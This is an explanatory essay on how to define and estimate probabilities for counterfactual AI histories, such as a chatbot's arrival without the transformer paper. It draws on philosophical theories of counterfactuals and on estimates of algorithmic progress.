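# Probabilities for counterfactual AI development trajectories

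## What does it mean to give a probability to an AI history that did not happen?

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if some past event had gone differently. People often claim that without a certain paper, company or law, artificial intelligence would have arrived later, earlier or in a different form, and they occasionally attach a probability. For example, *How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, an essay about OpenAI's GPT language models, gives a probability of "maybe 20%" that the transformer, the network design behind those models, slowed progress towards artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work).

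Google researchers introduced the transformer in the 2017 paper "Attention Is All You Need". Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) notes that the transformer is the "T" in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022. We can therefore also ask a more definite question. If the transformer paper had not appeared in 2017, how probable is it that a chatbot like ChatGPT would have been public by the end of 2022? The paper's absence is the antecedent of this question, and the public chatbot is its outcome. The events in between are a counterfactual trajectory of AI development.

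### Four statements that look alike

A forecaster in January 2017 could have made three different statements about such a chatbot, and somebody looking back today can make a fourth.

- A plain forecast: "There will be a public chatbot of this quality by the end of 2022." Its probability is P(B), with nothing supposed.
- A conditional forecast: "If nobody publishes the transformer this year, there will be such a chatbot by the end of 2022." This is the probability of B if the forecaster learns that A is true, or P(B|A).
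- An interventional forecast: "If a court order kept every transformer paper out of print until 2018, there would be such a chatbot by the end of 2022." Here something from outside brings A about, and the notation is P(B|do(A)).
- A backward-looking counterfactual: "If no transformer paper had appeared in 2017, there would still have been such a chatbot by the end of 2022." The speaker supposes A away from the facts, as with the court order, but also knows how things actually went after 2017.

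Learning that an event happened can justify different expectations from supposing that an outside cause forced it. *Probabilities of Counterfactuals* (Bradley 2021) illustrates this with Jim, a shrewd investor who rarely loses money, and a fashionable market that looks to outsiders like a bubble. An outsider who learns that Jim has bought in has evidence that the market is sound, and should expect him to profit. If the outsider instead supposes that something makes Jim buy, whatever he knows about the market, the purchase is no evidence that the market is sound, and a loss looks likely. Similarly, a forecaster who saw 2017 pass without a transformer paper would have had some reason to think the idea was further off than she had supposed, but not if she knew that a court order had blocked the paper.

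An example with illustrative figures shows how much the four can differ. Suppose the forecaster thinks that either several groups are close to the idea or it is far off.

| Illustrative assumption | Idea close at hand | Idea far off |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster's degree of belief, January 2017 | 60% | 40% |
| Probability that nobody publishes in 2017 | 10% | 70% |
| Probability of the chatbot by the end of 2022, given a 2017 paper | 60% | 40% |
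| Probability of the chatbot by the end of 2022, given no 2017 paper | 50% | 10% |

The plain forecast averages over all the possibilities and comes to 43%. For the conditional forecast, a silent year is seven times as likely if the idea is far off, so learning of one cuts her belief in "close at hand" from 60% to about 18%, and the probability of the chatbot falls to 17%. The court order leaves her belief at 60%, so the interventional forecast is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 34%. Somebody looking back knows that the paper came out in 2017 and that ChatGPT followed in 2022. Both facts are more likely if the idea was close at hand, so they raise that belief to about 87%. The counterfactual then has a probability of 0.87 × 0.5 + 0.13 × 0.1, about 45%.

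That last step is counterintuitive but correct on these assumptions. The transformer's success is evidence that the field was ready to advance, which raises the probability that it would have made similar progress without the transformer.

Hindsight can also push the other way. Bradley retells an example from the philosopher Dorothy Edgington, in which a man who set out late for a doctor's appointment thinks he would have been on time if he had left before noon. He changes his mind when the receptionist mentions that the railway has cancelled most trains. The cancellations did not depend on when he left home, so they also happen in the imagined history. It is much harder to settle which facts about AI after 2017 are similarly independent of the change we imagine. The chips already in design in 2017 probably are, but the money that poured into language models after ChatGPT surely is not.

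### The Oswald sentences

English grammar marks part of this difference. The standard example goes back to the philosopher Ernest Adams, who in 1970 compared two sentences about Kennedy's assassination, commonly worded as "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did" and "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, someone else would have."

Almost everyone accepts the sentence with "did". To assess it, a person adds "Oswald didn't do it" to everything she already believes, including that somebody shot Kennedy, and concludes that another gunman did. To assess the sentence with "would have", she instead removes Oswald's act from history, sets aside her beliefs about what led up to it, and works out what would have happened next. She can no longer hold Kennedy's death fixed, because it came after the act and was caused by it. She concludes that Kennedy would have survived the day unless a second gunman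 was waiting. Bradley calls the first way of supposing evidential and the second interventional.

The same pair of sentences can be written about AI. "If Google's researchers didn't invent the transformer, someone else did" is practically certain, because transformers exist. "If Google's researchers hadn't invented the transformer, someone else would have" may be true or false, and the existence of transformers does not settle it. Supporting it requires evidence about who else was working on the problem and how close they were to solving it.

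Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of present AI, told the New York Times that he lived with regrets over his work by using what he called the normal excuse: "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have" (Fortune, 2023). This counterfactual may well be true. How much comfort or excuse it offers depends on its probability, which he did not give, and on when somebody else would have done the work, which might have been one year later or twenty years later.

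### Credence, chance and frequency

A probability for a counterfactual could be a credence, a chance or a frequency. A credence is a person's degree of belief, like the forecaster's 60%. A chance is a property of the physical situation and doesn't depend on what anyone believes. For example, an unstable atom with a half-life of one day has a 50% chance of decaying within a day. A frequency is a share of cases. If, hypothetically, 3 out of 10 inventions that lost their first inventor were invented again within five years, the frequency would be 30%.

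Credence in a counterfactual can differ from the earlier chance of the outcome. In the puzzle known as Morgenbesser's coin, someone declines to bet that a fair coin will land heads, and it lands heads. Most people readily agree that she would have won if she had bet, so their credence in that counterfactual is close to 1. Yet the chance of heads before the toss was one half, and the result gives no reason to revise that. Bradley treats the puzzle as a serious obstacle for any theory that equates the probability of a counterfactual with the earlier chance.

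An imagined history also needs a divergence point, the moment it departs from the actual one. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, described a good candidate in The Batch's *AI Transformed*. He heard colleagues in a hallway proposing to replace LSTMs with attention, and was enthusiastic. LSTMs, or long short-term memory networks, were the leading design for text at the time and read it one word after another. Attention weighs how much each part of a text bears on every other part. If the imagined history diverges because Shazeer doesn't hear that conversation, his colleagues still have the idea, and somebody still has more than five years to make it work. A history that diverges on the day of publication instead begins with a finished transformer already at Google.

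### What a chatbot without transformers would have cost

Part of the running question can be tested by experiment, because researchers can still train LSTMs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) compares how much computation it took to train small LSTMs and transformers to the same accuracy at predicting text. It expresses the result as a compute-equivalent gain, where a gain of 10 means that the new design needs a tenth of the computation the old one did. The transformer's gain grew with scale, from 7.9 at a modest level of accuracy to 29 at a more demanding one and an estimated 77 at the computing budgets of 2017. Extrapolating to the budgets of 2023 gives a gain of 352 for the move from LSTMs to early transformers.

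An earlier paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), gives a much lower estimate. Its statistical fit to 103 transformers and 127 other published models gives a median gain of 7.2, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7. The paper equates this to nearly two years of algorithmic progress.

These factors can be converted roughly into time. Gundlach and colleagues cite a figure of 4.1 times a year for growth in the computing budgets of notable models. At that rate, developers would have needed about 1.4 years to make up a 7.2-fold handicap, about 3.1 years for a 77-fold one and about 4.2 years for a 352-fold one. Even the shortest of these periods would have delayed a chatbot built on LSTMs past the end of 2022 and into 2024.

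I̶t would be a mistake to read the answer to the question straight off this arithmetic, though.

The LSTMs in the experiments had at most about 20 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), thousands of times fewer than the models behind ChatGPT, so the larger factors are extrapolated far beyond the experiments. Gundlach and colleagues also left out later improvements to LSTMs, which researchers without transformers would have worked on. Both points suggest that the delay is quite uncertain, and the omission suggests that the true handicap was smaller. But the delay could also have been longer, because budgets grew so fast partly because spending on transformers paid off, and investors might have lost patience with LSTMs.

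Shazeer seems to think that AI could have advanced without transformers, but with more difficulty. In a 2024 panel that NVIDIA reported on, he compared the older networks to steam engines and transformers to internal combustion, and said that the industrial revolution could have run on steam, "but it would just have been a pain".

The answer also depends on whether somebody else would have found the transformer in 2018 or 2019, which the experiments don't test. Researchers were already adding attention to LSTMs before 2017, so the remaining step was to drop the LSTM. That makes early rediscovery plausible, and if it had come within a year, the disadvantages of LSTMs would hardly matter. Most of the disagreement about the running question is probably about whether rediscovery would have come that early.

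### Why the answer matters

People use counterfactuals to draw lessons from the past, which was the starting point for IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, a research programme of the American intelligence services. Google's late entry into chatbots is one example. In Cheeky Pint's *The history and future of AI at Google, with Sundar Pichai* (2026), Google's chief executive said that the company had already conceived the product in LaMDA, an internal chatbot, and that "in the multiverse" Google probably shipped it about nine months later. If he is right, OpenAI's release brought public chatbots forward by less than a year.

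Pichai has an interest in that answer, and he also told Cheeky Pint that the version he saw was too toxic to release at the time. A statement from November 2022, four weeks before ChatGPT came out, suggests a longer wait. Zoubin Ghahramani, then a vice president of research at Google, told the Associated Press that it would not be responsible for Google to lead in releasing such systems "at this stage" (carried in Fortune, 2023). Both men's remarks bear on a world without OpenAI's launch, which is a different antecedent from a world without the transformer paper and has its own probability.

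Credit and blame both depend on an estimate of how much sooner a technology arrived because of someone's work. Someone who sped up a dangerous technology by ten years is more to blame than someone who sped it up by a month, and a scientist who claims credit for an invention cannot easily avoid blame by saying it was coming anyway.

In policy questions, the imagined alternatives lie in the future. Fortune (2026) describes a six-month embargo at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. In *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, Albergotti (2026) reports that Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, thinks the retreat from open research has slowed the field. Staff at leading laboratories mostly told Albergotti that it makes no difference, because people change employers so often that the ideas travel with them. Neither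 side gave a figure for the effect. A government considering restrictions on publication would need one, and it would have to come from an interventional forecast. Laboratories that choose secrecy may do so because they have found something valuable, so their pace of progress is a poor guide to what imposed secrecy would do.

### Two doubts

The question about the transformer may have no definite answer. "The paper had not appeared" could mean that nobody had the idea, that Google had it and kept it secret, or that the paper came out a year late. Secrecy is plausible. *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (Slashdot, 2025) quotes a DeepMind researcher who could not imagine the company "putting out the transformer papers for general use now". If Google kept the idea secret, it has a transformer and OpenAI perhaps does not, and the outcome depends heavily on Google's willingness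 to release a chatbot. If nobody had the idea, the outcome depends on what LSTMs can do. Someone who gives a single probability has either chosen among these histories or averaged over them, and there may be no correct way to do either.

The other doubt is that counterfactual probabilities can't be checked against what happened. Forecasters grade themselves with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. The illustrative plain forecast of 43% would have scored about 0.32 when ChatGPT came out. The counterfactual figure of 45% can't be scored because there will never be a result to put into the formula.

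## When is such a probability well defined?

"The paper had not appeared" covers a secret transformer, a late one and none at all, and these lead to different histories. A claim of this kind has a definite probability only once its author has settled five things:

- the antecedent: what exactly does not happen, and for how long;
- the divergence point: when the imagined history leaves the actual one;
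- what stays constant: which facts about the actual world carry over;
- the outcome and its date: which event counts, and by when;
- a weighting: how probable each way is in which the antecedent could have come true.

Philosophers have argued longest about what stays constant. *Counterfactuals* (Edgington, 2008) points out that every theory of counterfactuals has to say what a person keeps and what she gives up when she supposes something contrary to fact. The usual picture, which Edgington takes from the philosopher David Lewis, also supplies a divergence point. The imagined history matches the actual one until shortly before the antecedent, leaves it at an inconspicuous fork, and obeys the actual laws of nature afterwards. Edgington allows exceptions, and would update the chances at the fork using later facts that the change could not have affected.

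"Shortly before" is vague, which matters a good deal when the antecedent concerns a piece of research. Fernandes (2024), in *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals*, offers the more definite rule of rewinding the world to a time when the antecedent had a reasonable probability of coming about. The day before the transformer paper came out, it was almost certain to appear that year. Under her rule, we would therefore presumably rewind to a point when the project could still have failed.

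### One antecedent, two answers

The weighting is easy to overlook but can change the answer a lot. Suppose no transformer paper appears in 2017, and we again want the probability of a public chatbot like ChatGPT by the end of 2022. The antecedent could come true because the paper is briefly delayed, because the approach is rediscovered years later, or because researchers drop it. The figures in the table are illustrative and separate from those in the earlier example.

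| How the antecedent comes true | Probability of the chatbot by the end of 2022 | First analyst's weights | Second analyst's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short delay | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Rediscovery years later | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Researchers drop the approach | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The first analyst's answer is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.485. The second's is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.24. They agree on how likely the chatbot is in every row, so the first answer is about twice the second only because they disagree about why there would have been no paper.

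Better evidence about what LSTMs can do wouldn't make the two analysts agree, because it would mainly affect the bottom row. If both analysts raised 0.05 to 0.25 after seeing new experiments, their answers would become 0.505 and 0.32.

An analyst who declines to give weights can still say that the answer lies between 0.05 and 0.7, whatever the weights are. If she assumes only that a short delay is at least as probable as either alternative, the lower end rises to about 0.32, which rules out the second analyst's original answer. In many cases the evidence probably supports only a range like this.

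The weights depend largely on the choice of divergence point. If the imagined history starts from a finished manuscript at Google, a short delay is by far the most likely way for 2017 to pass without a paper. If it starts while attention without LSTMs is still a proposal in a hallway, the team might never get the design to work, and more weight belongs in the lower rows. Two people who disagree over whether the probability is 0.485 or 0.24 may be imagining different starting points.

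### Why counting does not supply the weights

Equal weights don't settle the probability, because the result depends on how the possibilities are divided, even when no new information about 2017 is added. A third each for the three rows gives about 0.32, but nothing in the history of AI divides the possibilities into exactly three. If "short delay" is split into a delay at Google and a quick discovery elsewhere, each with the same 0.7, equal weights on the four rows give 0.41. If the bottom row is split instead, into "researchers try the approach and give up" and "nobody tries it", equal weights give 0.25.

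Quantities on a continuous scale have the same problem. Suppose rediscovery would have taken between one and nine years. If every length of delay in that range is equally likely, the probability that the delay is under five years is 50%. Treating every pace of work as equally likely, from one ninth of the job per year to the whole job per year, seems just as neutral but raises that probability to 90%. The classic case is Joseph Bertrand's nineteenth-century puzzle, in which three reasonable ways of drawing a chord of a circle "at random" give probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 that the chord is longer than a side of the equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle.

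Counting cases works when there is independent reason to think they are equally likely, as with the faces of a fair die, but it fails for a loaded die. *Counterfactuals and Probability*, Andreas's review of the philosopher Moritz Schulz's book of the same name, uses the loaded die to explain Schulz's proposal to weight each relevant possibility by its objective chance of coming about, given that the antecedent is true. Estimating these chances for the transformer would require evidence about the research itself, such as how many groups were working on attention and how readily their managers cancelled such projects.

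### The most similar world

The best-known theory of counterfactuals is meant to work without weights. Robert Stalnaker, in 1968, and Lewis, in 1973, proposed that "If A had happened, B would have happened" is true if, among the possible worlds where A happens, B happens in the one most like the actual world. Lewis allowed several worlds to tie as closest, and required B to happen in all of them.

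The rule is plausible for a match that nobody struck, but it helps much less with "if OpenAI had not existed". The founders could have failed to agree in 2015, failed to raise money, or started the same laboratory under another name. If we choose the case that most resembles actual history overall, we choose the renamed laboratory. OpenAI's absence then makes almost no difference, which is not what anyone asking the question means.

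Lewis's default emphasizes an exact match with the past and gives little or no weight to resemblance after the fork, so it favours a late fork. A world in which OpenAI closes a week before ChatGPT's release matches the actual past for as long as possible, but by then OpenAI has already published its GPT-3 language model and shown its rivals what large models can do. Sundar Pichai's guess that Google would have shipped a chatbot about nine months later fits a late fork. Measuring OpenAI's overall contribution requires an early one. Even if we set the fork in 2015, many equally small changes could have led the founders to go their separate ways. The researchers might end up at Google or at universities depending on the change, and we can't use similarity to choose between these outcomes.

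When several worlds are equally close to the actual one and the outcome occurs in only some of them, Lewis's rule makes the "would have" sentence false and Stalnaker's leaves it indeterminate, so neither rule gives a probability such as 0.485.

The difficulty also arises outside AI. In an example from Andreas, Schulz did not buy a ticket in a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets. He is right to be very confident that a ticket of his would have lost. Yet there is a relevant possibility in which it wins, so on the standard rule he can be certain that "my ticket would have lost" is not true. Schulz's remedy is to suppose that some function picks one relevant world arbitrarily, and that the sentence is true if the ticket loses there. The sentence then has a 99.9% probability of being true, as it should. Andreas objects that nobody could ever know which world the function picks, and suspects that such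 a hidden fact would make the future determinate even where physics leaves it open. These seem to be serious drawbacks.

The philosopher Alan Hájek (2025) argues that similarity is the wrong starting point because it runs into problems with chancy outcomes and with antecedents that are disjunctive or unspecific. "No OpenAI" is a highly disjunctive and unspecific antecedent. Hájek proposes using conditional chances instead of the most similar worlds.

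### Supposing what everyone knows to be false

Textbooks define P(B|A) as P(A and B) divided by P(A), so conditional chances and credences are undefined when P(A) is zero. Anyone who is certain that the transformer paper appeared in 2017 gives its absence a probability of zero, so for them any probability conditional on its absence is 0/0.

The philosopher Karl Popper and the mathematician Alfréd Rényi both avoided the division by making conditional probability basic. On their approach, P(B|A) obeys its own axioms, and the ordinary P(B) is the special case in which the condition is certain. The central axiom is a multiplication rule, P(B and C|A) = P(B|A) × P(C|A and B), which involves no division. This is useful outside philosophy too. A point chosen at random on the Earth's surface has probability zero of lying exactly on the equator, but if it did, the probability of its being in the western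 hemisphere would be one half.

The repair solves only part of the problem for AI histories. The axioms permit a value for P(B|A) when P(A) is zero, but they don't determine it. Hájek adds in *Probabilities of counterfactuals and counterfactual probabilities* (2014) that they don't even guarantee a value for every antecedent. The axioms also leave open which kind of supposing P(B|A) represents. A person's present conditional credences give the "did" reading of the Oswald sentences, but the claims here need the "would have" reading.

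Another way to avoid the zero is to use probabilities from a time when the antecedent was still open. In January 2017 the forecaster in the earlier example gave a 34% probability to a year without a transformer paper, so her ratio was defined. But an earlier credence can be badly wrong for this purpose, as the philosopher Ernest Adams showed with an example. Leitgeb (2012) retells it in *A Probabilistic Semantics for Counterfactuals. Part A*.

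A box has two buttons, a and b, and a light that comes on if and only if someone has pressed exactly one of them. The presses are independent, with probability one in a thousand for a and one in a million for b. Before we see whether the light is on, its probability given that someone pressed b is 0.999, because almost certainly no one pressed a. Suppose we then see the light come on. Someone almost certainly pressed a, in which case pressing b as well would have kept the light off, so 0.999 is the wrong probability for the light coming on had b been pressed.

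The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed a formula that gets this right. List the hypotheses about how the world actually is, and for each one multiply your present credence in it by the chance of B given A if that hypothesis is true. Then add up the products:

probability of "if A, B would have happened" = Σ credence(h) × chance of B given A under h

For the box, the answer is about 0.001. All of it comes from the hypothesis "someone pressed only b", which has a credence of about 0.001. The hypothesis "someone pressed only a" contributes nothing, despite its credence of about 0.999. The earlier 45% for the transformer came from the same kind of calculation, with "idea close at hand" and "idea far off" as the hypotheses.

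### Probabilities without truth values

Edgington thinks a counterfactual is a judgement about an outcome, made under a supposition. It can have a probability, but no further fact makes it true or false. Someone who says "0.485" seems to mean that a certain statement is 48.5% likely to be true, which on her view is a mistake.

Her argument starts from how easily forecasts turn into counterfactuals. A doctor is 90% sure that a patient will recover if he has an operation. The patient declines. The doctor, who has learned nothing relevant since, now says it is 90% likely that he would have recovered with the operation. On Lewis's rule, she should call "he would have recovered" certainly false, because some of the relevant ways the operation could have gone end badly. It would be very odd for the patient's refusal to lower her confidence from 90% to zero.

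She also argues that an antecedent restricts what we count, as "red" does in "90% of the red balls have a black spot." That sentence describes a share of the red balls, not of everything in the bag. Similarly, a 90% probability for a counterfactual is a share of the possibilities in which its antecedent holds, and there need be no single statement that is true in 90% of all possibilities. If she is right, nobody could look up what would have happened without the transformer, even with complete knowledge of the actual world.

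Hájek (2014) doubts that numbers like this deserve the name "probability". Under the additivity axiom, the probability that either of two incompatible statements is true is the sum of their separate probabilities. But people normally define "or" and "incompatible" in terms of truth, so if counterfactuals are never true or false, it isn't clear what the axiom requires of them. He points out that the "would have" sentence about Oswald, joined to its own denial by "or", looks like a logical truth with probability 1, and it is hard to see how it could be a logical truth if neither half has a truth value.

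His other objection concerns bets. A person's probability for an event normally determines what she should pay for a bet on it. The natural bet on the counterfactual "if A had happened, B would have happened" is a conditional bet, which pays $1 if A and B both happen, pays nothing if A happens without B, and is called off if A doesn't happen. Suppose you know that nobody tossed a certain fair die at noon. "If someone had tossed it, it would have landed higher than 1" has a probability of 5/6, but the bet is worth nothing to you because you know it is off.

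Edgington's defender can reply that 5/6 is what the bet was worth just before noon, when the toss was still possible. Hájek answers that your probabilities are supposed to guide you, rather than a fictional version of you at another time, though he doesn't claim to have settled the matter. The usual arguments that credences should obey the laws of probability have a similar gap. One of them relies on measuring how far each credence is from the truth value of the claim it's about, and Edgington's counterfactuals don't have truth values.

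These objections seem stronger against a general theory of counterfactuals than against ordinary claims about AI histories, most of which need only one supposition at a time. Hájek grants that additivity makes sense under a single supposition. If no transformer paper had appeared, the chatbot would have come by the end of 2022, in 2023 or 2024, later, or never, and an analyst's probabilities for these outcomes should sum to 1. Problems arise when she combines different suppositions, such as "without the transformer, a chatbot by 2022" and "without OpenAI, a chatbot by 2024".

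The objection about bets is weaker still, because people don't usually want these probabilities for betting. Edgington thinks their main use is in working out what is actually true. For example, a doctor rules out liver disease because the blood test was normal and probably would not have been if the patient had had the disease. A probability can support that inference even though no bet on the counterfactual would ever pay out.

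### True when the chance is high enough

Hannes Leitgeb keeps truth values for counterfactuals. On his account, "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true when the chance of B given A is very high. "If the match were struck, it would light" is therefore true of a dry match in ordinary air, even if there is a tiny chance that it would fail. The account also distinguishes denying a conditional from asserting the opposite one. "It's not the case that the match would light" means that the chance of it lighting is not very high, which doesn't imply that it would probably stay unlit. Edgington's view offers no obvious way to make this distinction.

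Hájek replies that "would" and "would very probably" mean different things. Suppose a doctor tells your father that he would very probably survive taking a pill, and he takes it and dies. The doctor may still have spoken truly. If she had said that he would survive, she would have been wrong, and you would have a much stronger case against her in court.

He supports this with the example of a lottery that was never held but would have had 1,000,001 tickets and one winner. If a "very high" chance is one above 0.999999, each ticket would have had a very high chance of losing. On Leitgeb's account, "ticket 1 would have lost" is therefore true, and so is the same sentence about every other ticket. If two things would each have happened, they would have happened together, so every ticket would have lost, which contradicts the assumption that one would have won. Raising the threshold doesn't help,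 because a larger lottery produces the same contradiction for any threshold below certainty.

Leitgeb can say that such sentences are only approximately true, and that approximate truths don't always combine. Hájek answers that a high chance of something doesn't make it nearly true. A coin with a 99% chance of heads may land tails, and then "it landed heads" is simply false. He mentions that Leitgeb's later work keeps the rule about combining and makes the truth of the sentences depend heavily on context. For Hájek, even a chance of 1 is not enough to make a counterfactual true, and he accepts that most ordinary counterfactuals are false.

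A more basic worry for AI histories is that the required chance may not exist. Hájek lists ways for Oswald not to have killed Kennedy: he missed, he became a loyal bodyguard, he never existed, no humans ever existed. He doubts that such a varied collection has a chance, and the events also involve free choices, which may have no chances at all. "The transformer paper had not appeared" is just as broad unless someone narrows it, and it also involves the choices of researchers and managers.

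Leitgeb's account also shows that a percentage stated without explanation can be ambiguous, because it could be either of two probabilities. Suppose an analyst counts a counterfactual as true only if the chance of its outcome meets a bar of 0.95. She is 50% sure that the chance of a chatbot without the transformer was 0.99, and 50% sure that it was 0.49. By Skyrms's formula, her probability for the chatbot under that supposition is 74%. But her probability that "there would have been a chatbot" is true, in Leitgeb's sense, is only 50%. Leitgeb accepts both probabilities and gives them different uses.

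### What the triviality results prove

In 1976 Lewis proved that the probability of the statement "if A, B" cannot always equal the probability of B on the supposition of A, at least for "if" sentences of the "did" kind. Yet it seems obvious that the two should be equal. In Schultheis's example from *Counterfactual Probability*, a card is drawn from an ordinary deck. Your confidence that the card is a diamond if it is red should equal the share of red cards that are diamonds, which is one half.

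Lewis's proof takes a few lines. Suppose that "if red, diamond" is an ordinary statement, and that its probability equals P(diamond|red) for every reasonable state of belief. Split the possibilities by whether the card is a diamond. If you learned that it was one, your probability for "diamond, given red" would be 1. If you learned that it wasn't, that probability would be 0. The overall probability of the statement is the average of the two, weighted by how likely each discovery is:

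P(if red, diamond) = 1 × P(diamond) + 0 × P(not diamond) = P(diamond) = 1/4

But the probability was supposed to be one half. On these assumptions, the "if" part would never make any difference, which is why philosophers call this triviality.

Williams (2012), in *Counterfactual Triviality*, extends the argument to "would have". Wu (2022), in *Counterfactual Triviality and Structural Causal Models*, sets out its four premises:

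- your credence in "if A, C would have happened" equals your credence in C when you suppose A contrary to fact;
- if you know the chances, that second credence equals the chance of C given A;
- if you know the chance of any statement, counterfactuals included, your credence in the statement equals that chance;
- if you take a possible set of chances and condition it on some fact, you get another possible set of chances.

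Together they imply that the chance of "if A, C would have happened" equals the chance of C. That would be absurd for AI. If the chance of a public chatbot by the end of 2022 was 43%, then "without the transformer, there would have been a chatbot" would also have a 43% chance, and so would "with twice as many researchers, there would have been a chatbot".

Leitgeb has a related proof that is easier to follow. Imagine somebody who knows everything about the actual world, including that the chance of B given A is one half. If the counterfactual is an ordinary statement, it is true or false in that world, so her credence in it should be 1 or 0. But by Skyrms's formula, her credence should be one half. The two values can agree for every such person only if all the relevant chances are 0 or 1.

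These results prove that certain attractive assumptions can't all be true, not that counterfactual probabilities are meaningless. Philosophers differ on which assumption to give up. Edgington gives up the assumption that counterfactuals are statements with truth values. Leitgeb keeps the truth values but gives up the idea that the probability of truth always equals the probability under supposition. Wu argues that two of Williams's premises apply to different types of counterfactual, so the "credence in C when you suppose A" is not the same quantity in both. Santorio (2025), in *Probabilities of Counterfactuals Are Counterfactual Probabilities*, rejects the step that identifies the chance of the outcome under a counterfactual supposition with an ordinary conditional chance. Lewis's and Williams's proofs also both assume that an "if" sentence expresses the same statement in every state of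 belief, which one could deny.

Someone estimating the effect of a paper or a company can safely give a probability for the outcome under a stated supposition. If she presents the same number as the probability that some hidden fact holds, she needs to explain which assumption she rejects.

### A test for any claim of this kind

A reader can check a claim about an AI history that did not happen with six questions:

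1. Would two people who saw the whole imagined history agree on whether the outcome had occurred by the stated date?
2. When does the imagined history leave the actual one, and could the antecedent really have come true at that point?
3. Which later facts does the author carry over, and could the change have affected any of them?
4. What are two quite different ways for the antecedent to come true? If they lead to different outcomes, what weights does the author give them?
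5. Does the answer change if you split one of those ways in two? If so, the author was counting possibilities instead of weighing them.
6. How far does the answer move across all the weights that you find reasonable? If it moves a lot, the range is the honest answer.

The "maybe 20%" probability that the transformer slowed progress towards artificial general intelligence fails at the first question. It doesn't specify an alternative history for comparison or a measure of progress with a date. Pichai's remark is better defined because it has a fairly clear antecedent, in which OpenAI doesn't launch ChatGPT, and a clear outcome about nine months later. But it lacks a numerical probability, and it doesn't distinguish a world where OpenAI launches a little later from one where it never launches, although the pressure on Google would have been quite different in each.

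## Do these probabilities describe the world or our knowledge of it?

The illustrative 45% for a chatbot without the transformer paper combines two kinds of probability. The weights of 87% and 13% are credences about how close the idea was in 2017. They multiply 50% and 10%, which are meant to describe how events could have unfolded from each starting point and might be chances. The main accounts of counterfactual probability disagree about how much of such a probability should come from the speaker and how much from the world. Each account has a short formula, in which A > B means "if A had happened, B would have happened" and P is a person's credence today.

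### Earlier credence

The simplest account goes back to the time before anyone knew whether A would happen. A person's probability for the counterfactual today is the credence she had then, written P₀, in B given A:

P(A > B) = P₀(B|A)

This works well for the Oswald sentences. Before the assassination, hardly anyone would have expected a second gunman to kill Kennedy if Oswald didn't, so "someone else would have" gets a low probability. But Ernest Adams considered and rejected this account, partly because the formula ignores everything the person has learned since, as his example of a box with two buttons and a light shows.

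Bradley's example of an investor, Jim, shows another problem with the formula. It counts his buying as evidence that the market is sound, so it gives a high probability to "if Jim had bought, he would have made money", even though the market is probably a bubble. The same error would arise in the transformer case, where the forecaster would have to keep her conditional forecast of 17% as her probability for the counterfactual even after seeing ChatGPT.

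Bradley thinks nobody defends the account any more, but *Estimating Conditional Chances and Evaluating Counterfactuals* (2014) still tries to solve Adams's puzzle in a way that is consistent with Adams's own proposal about counterfactuals.

### Earlier chance

Brian Skyrms's formula, which gave the right answer for the box, uses past chances instead of past credences:

P(A > B) = Σ P(h) × chₕ(B|A)

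Here chₕ(B|A) is the chance of B given A under hypothesis h, while A was still open. Hindsight can change the credences P(h) but not these past chances. Jim's reputation is no longer a problem, because the market's chance of rising doesn't depend on whether he buys.

Skyrms was persuaded by the triviality proofs that conditionals have no truth values, so he didn't regard the result as the probability that a conditional is true. Dorr (2024) makes a bolder proposal in *Some theses about the chances of counterfactuals*, which draws on joint work with John Hawthorne. In its first formulation, the proposal is that the objective chance that B would happen if A did equals the chance of B given A, provided that this conditional chance exists. A counterfactual would then have a chance that doesn't depend on what anyone believes.

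The following calculation shows where Skyrms's formula runs into difficulty. Suppose a laboratory is about to train a network with a new design, and a researcher declines to bet that the run will succeed. Physically random numbers set the network's starting point, and her bet would not affect the run. She considers three hypotheses about the chance of success, with illustrative credences.

| Chance of success | Credence before the run | Chance × credence | Credence after a success |
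|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Total | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |

Before the run, the probability of "if I had bet on success, I would have won" is 0.25. The run then succeeds, which eliminates the first hypothesis. Dividing the other two products by 0.25 gives new credences of 0.6 and 0.4, so the formula now gives 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7. But since the run succeeded, she seems entitled to be certain that she would have won.

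The missing 0.3 comes from the hypothesis that the chance was 0.5, which a success doesn't rule out. In the extreme case of Morgenbesser's coin, everyone knows the chance is 0.5, and even after the coin lands heads, the formula still gives 0.5 for "if you had bet, you would have won".

Bradley adds a variant that is even more awkward for the formula. In it, you bet on heads and win. Someone who thinks you didn't bet says you would have won if you had. You would naturally agree, and add that you did bet. Yet according to the formula, his remark is as likely to be false as true.

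The 0.7 is instead the exact probability that the run would succeed again if the laboratory repeated it with fresh random numbers.

### Chance plus later facts

Edgington keeps the earlier chances but updates them on what happened afterwards:

P(A > B) = Σ P(h) × chₕ(B|A and S)

S contains the later facts that are causally independent of A and affect the chance of B. The researcher's bet had no influence on the run, so the run's success belongs in S, and the probability rises from 0.7 to 1.

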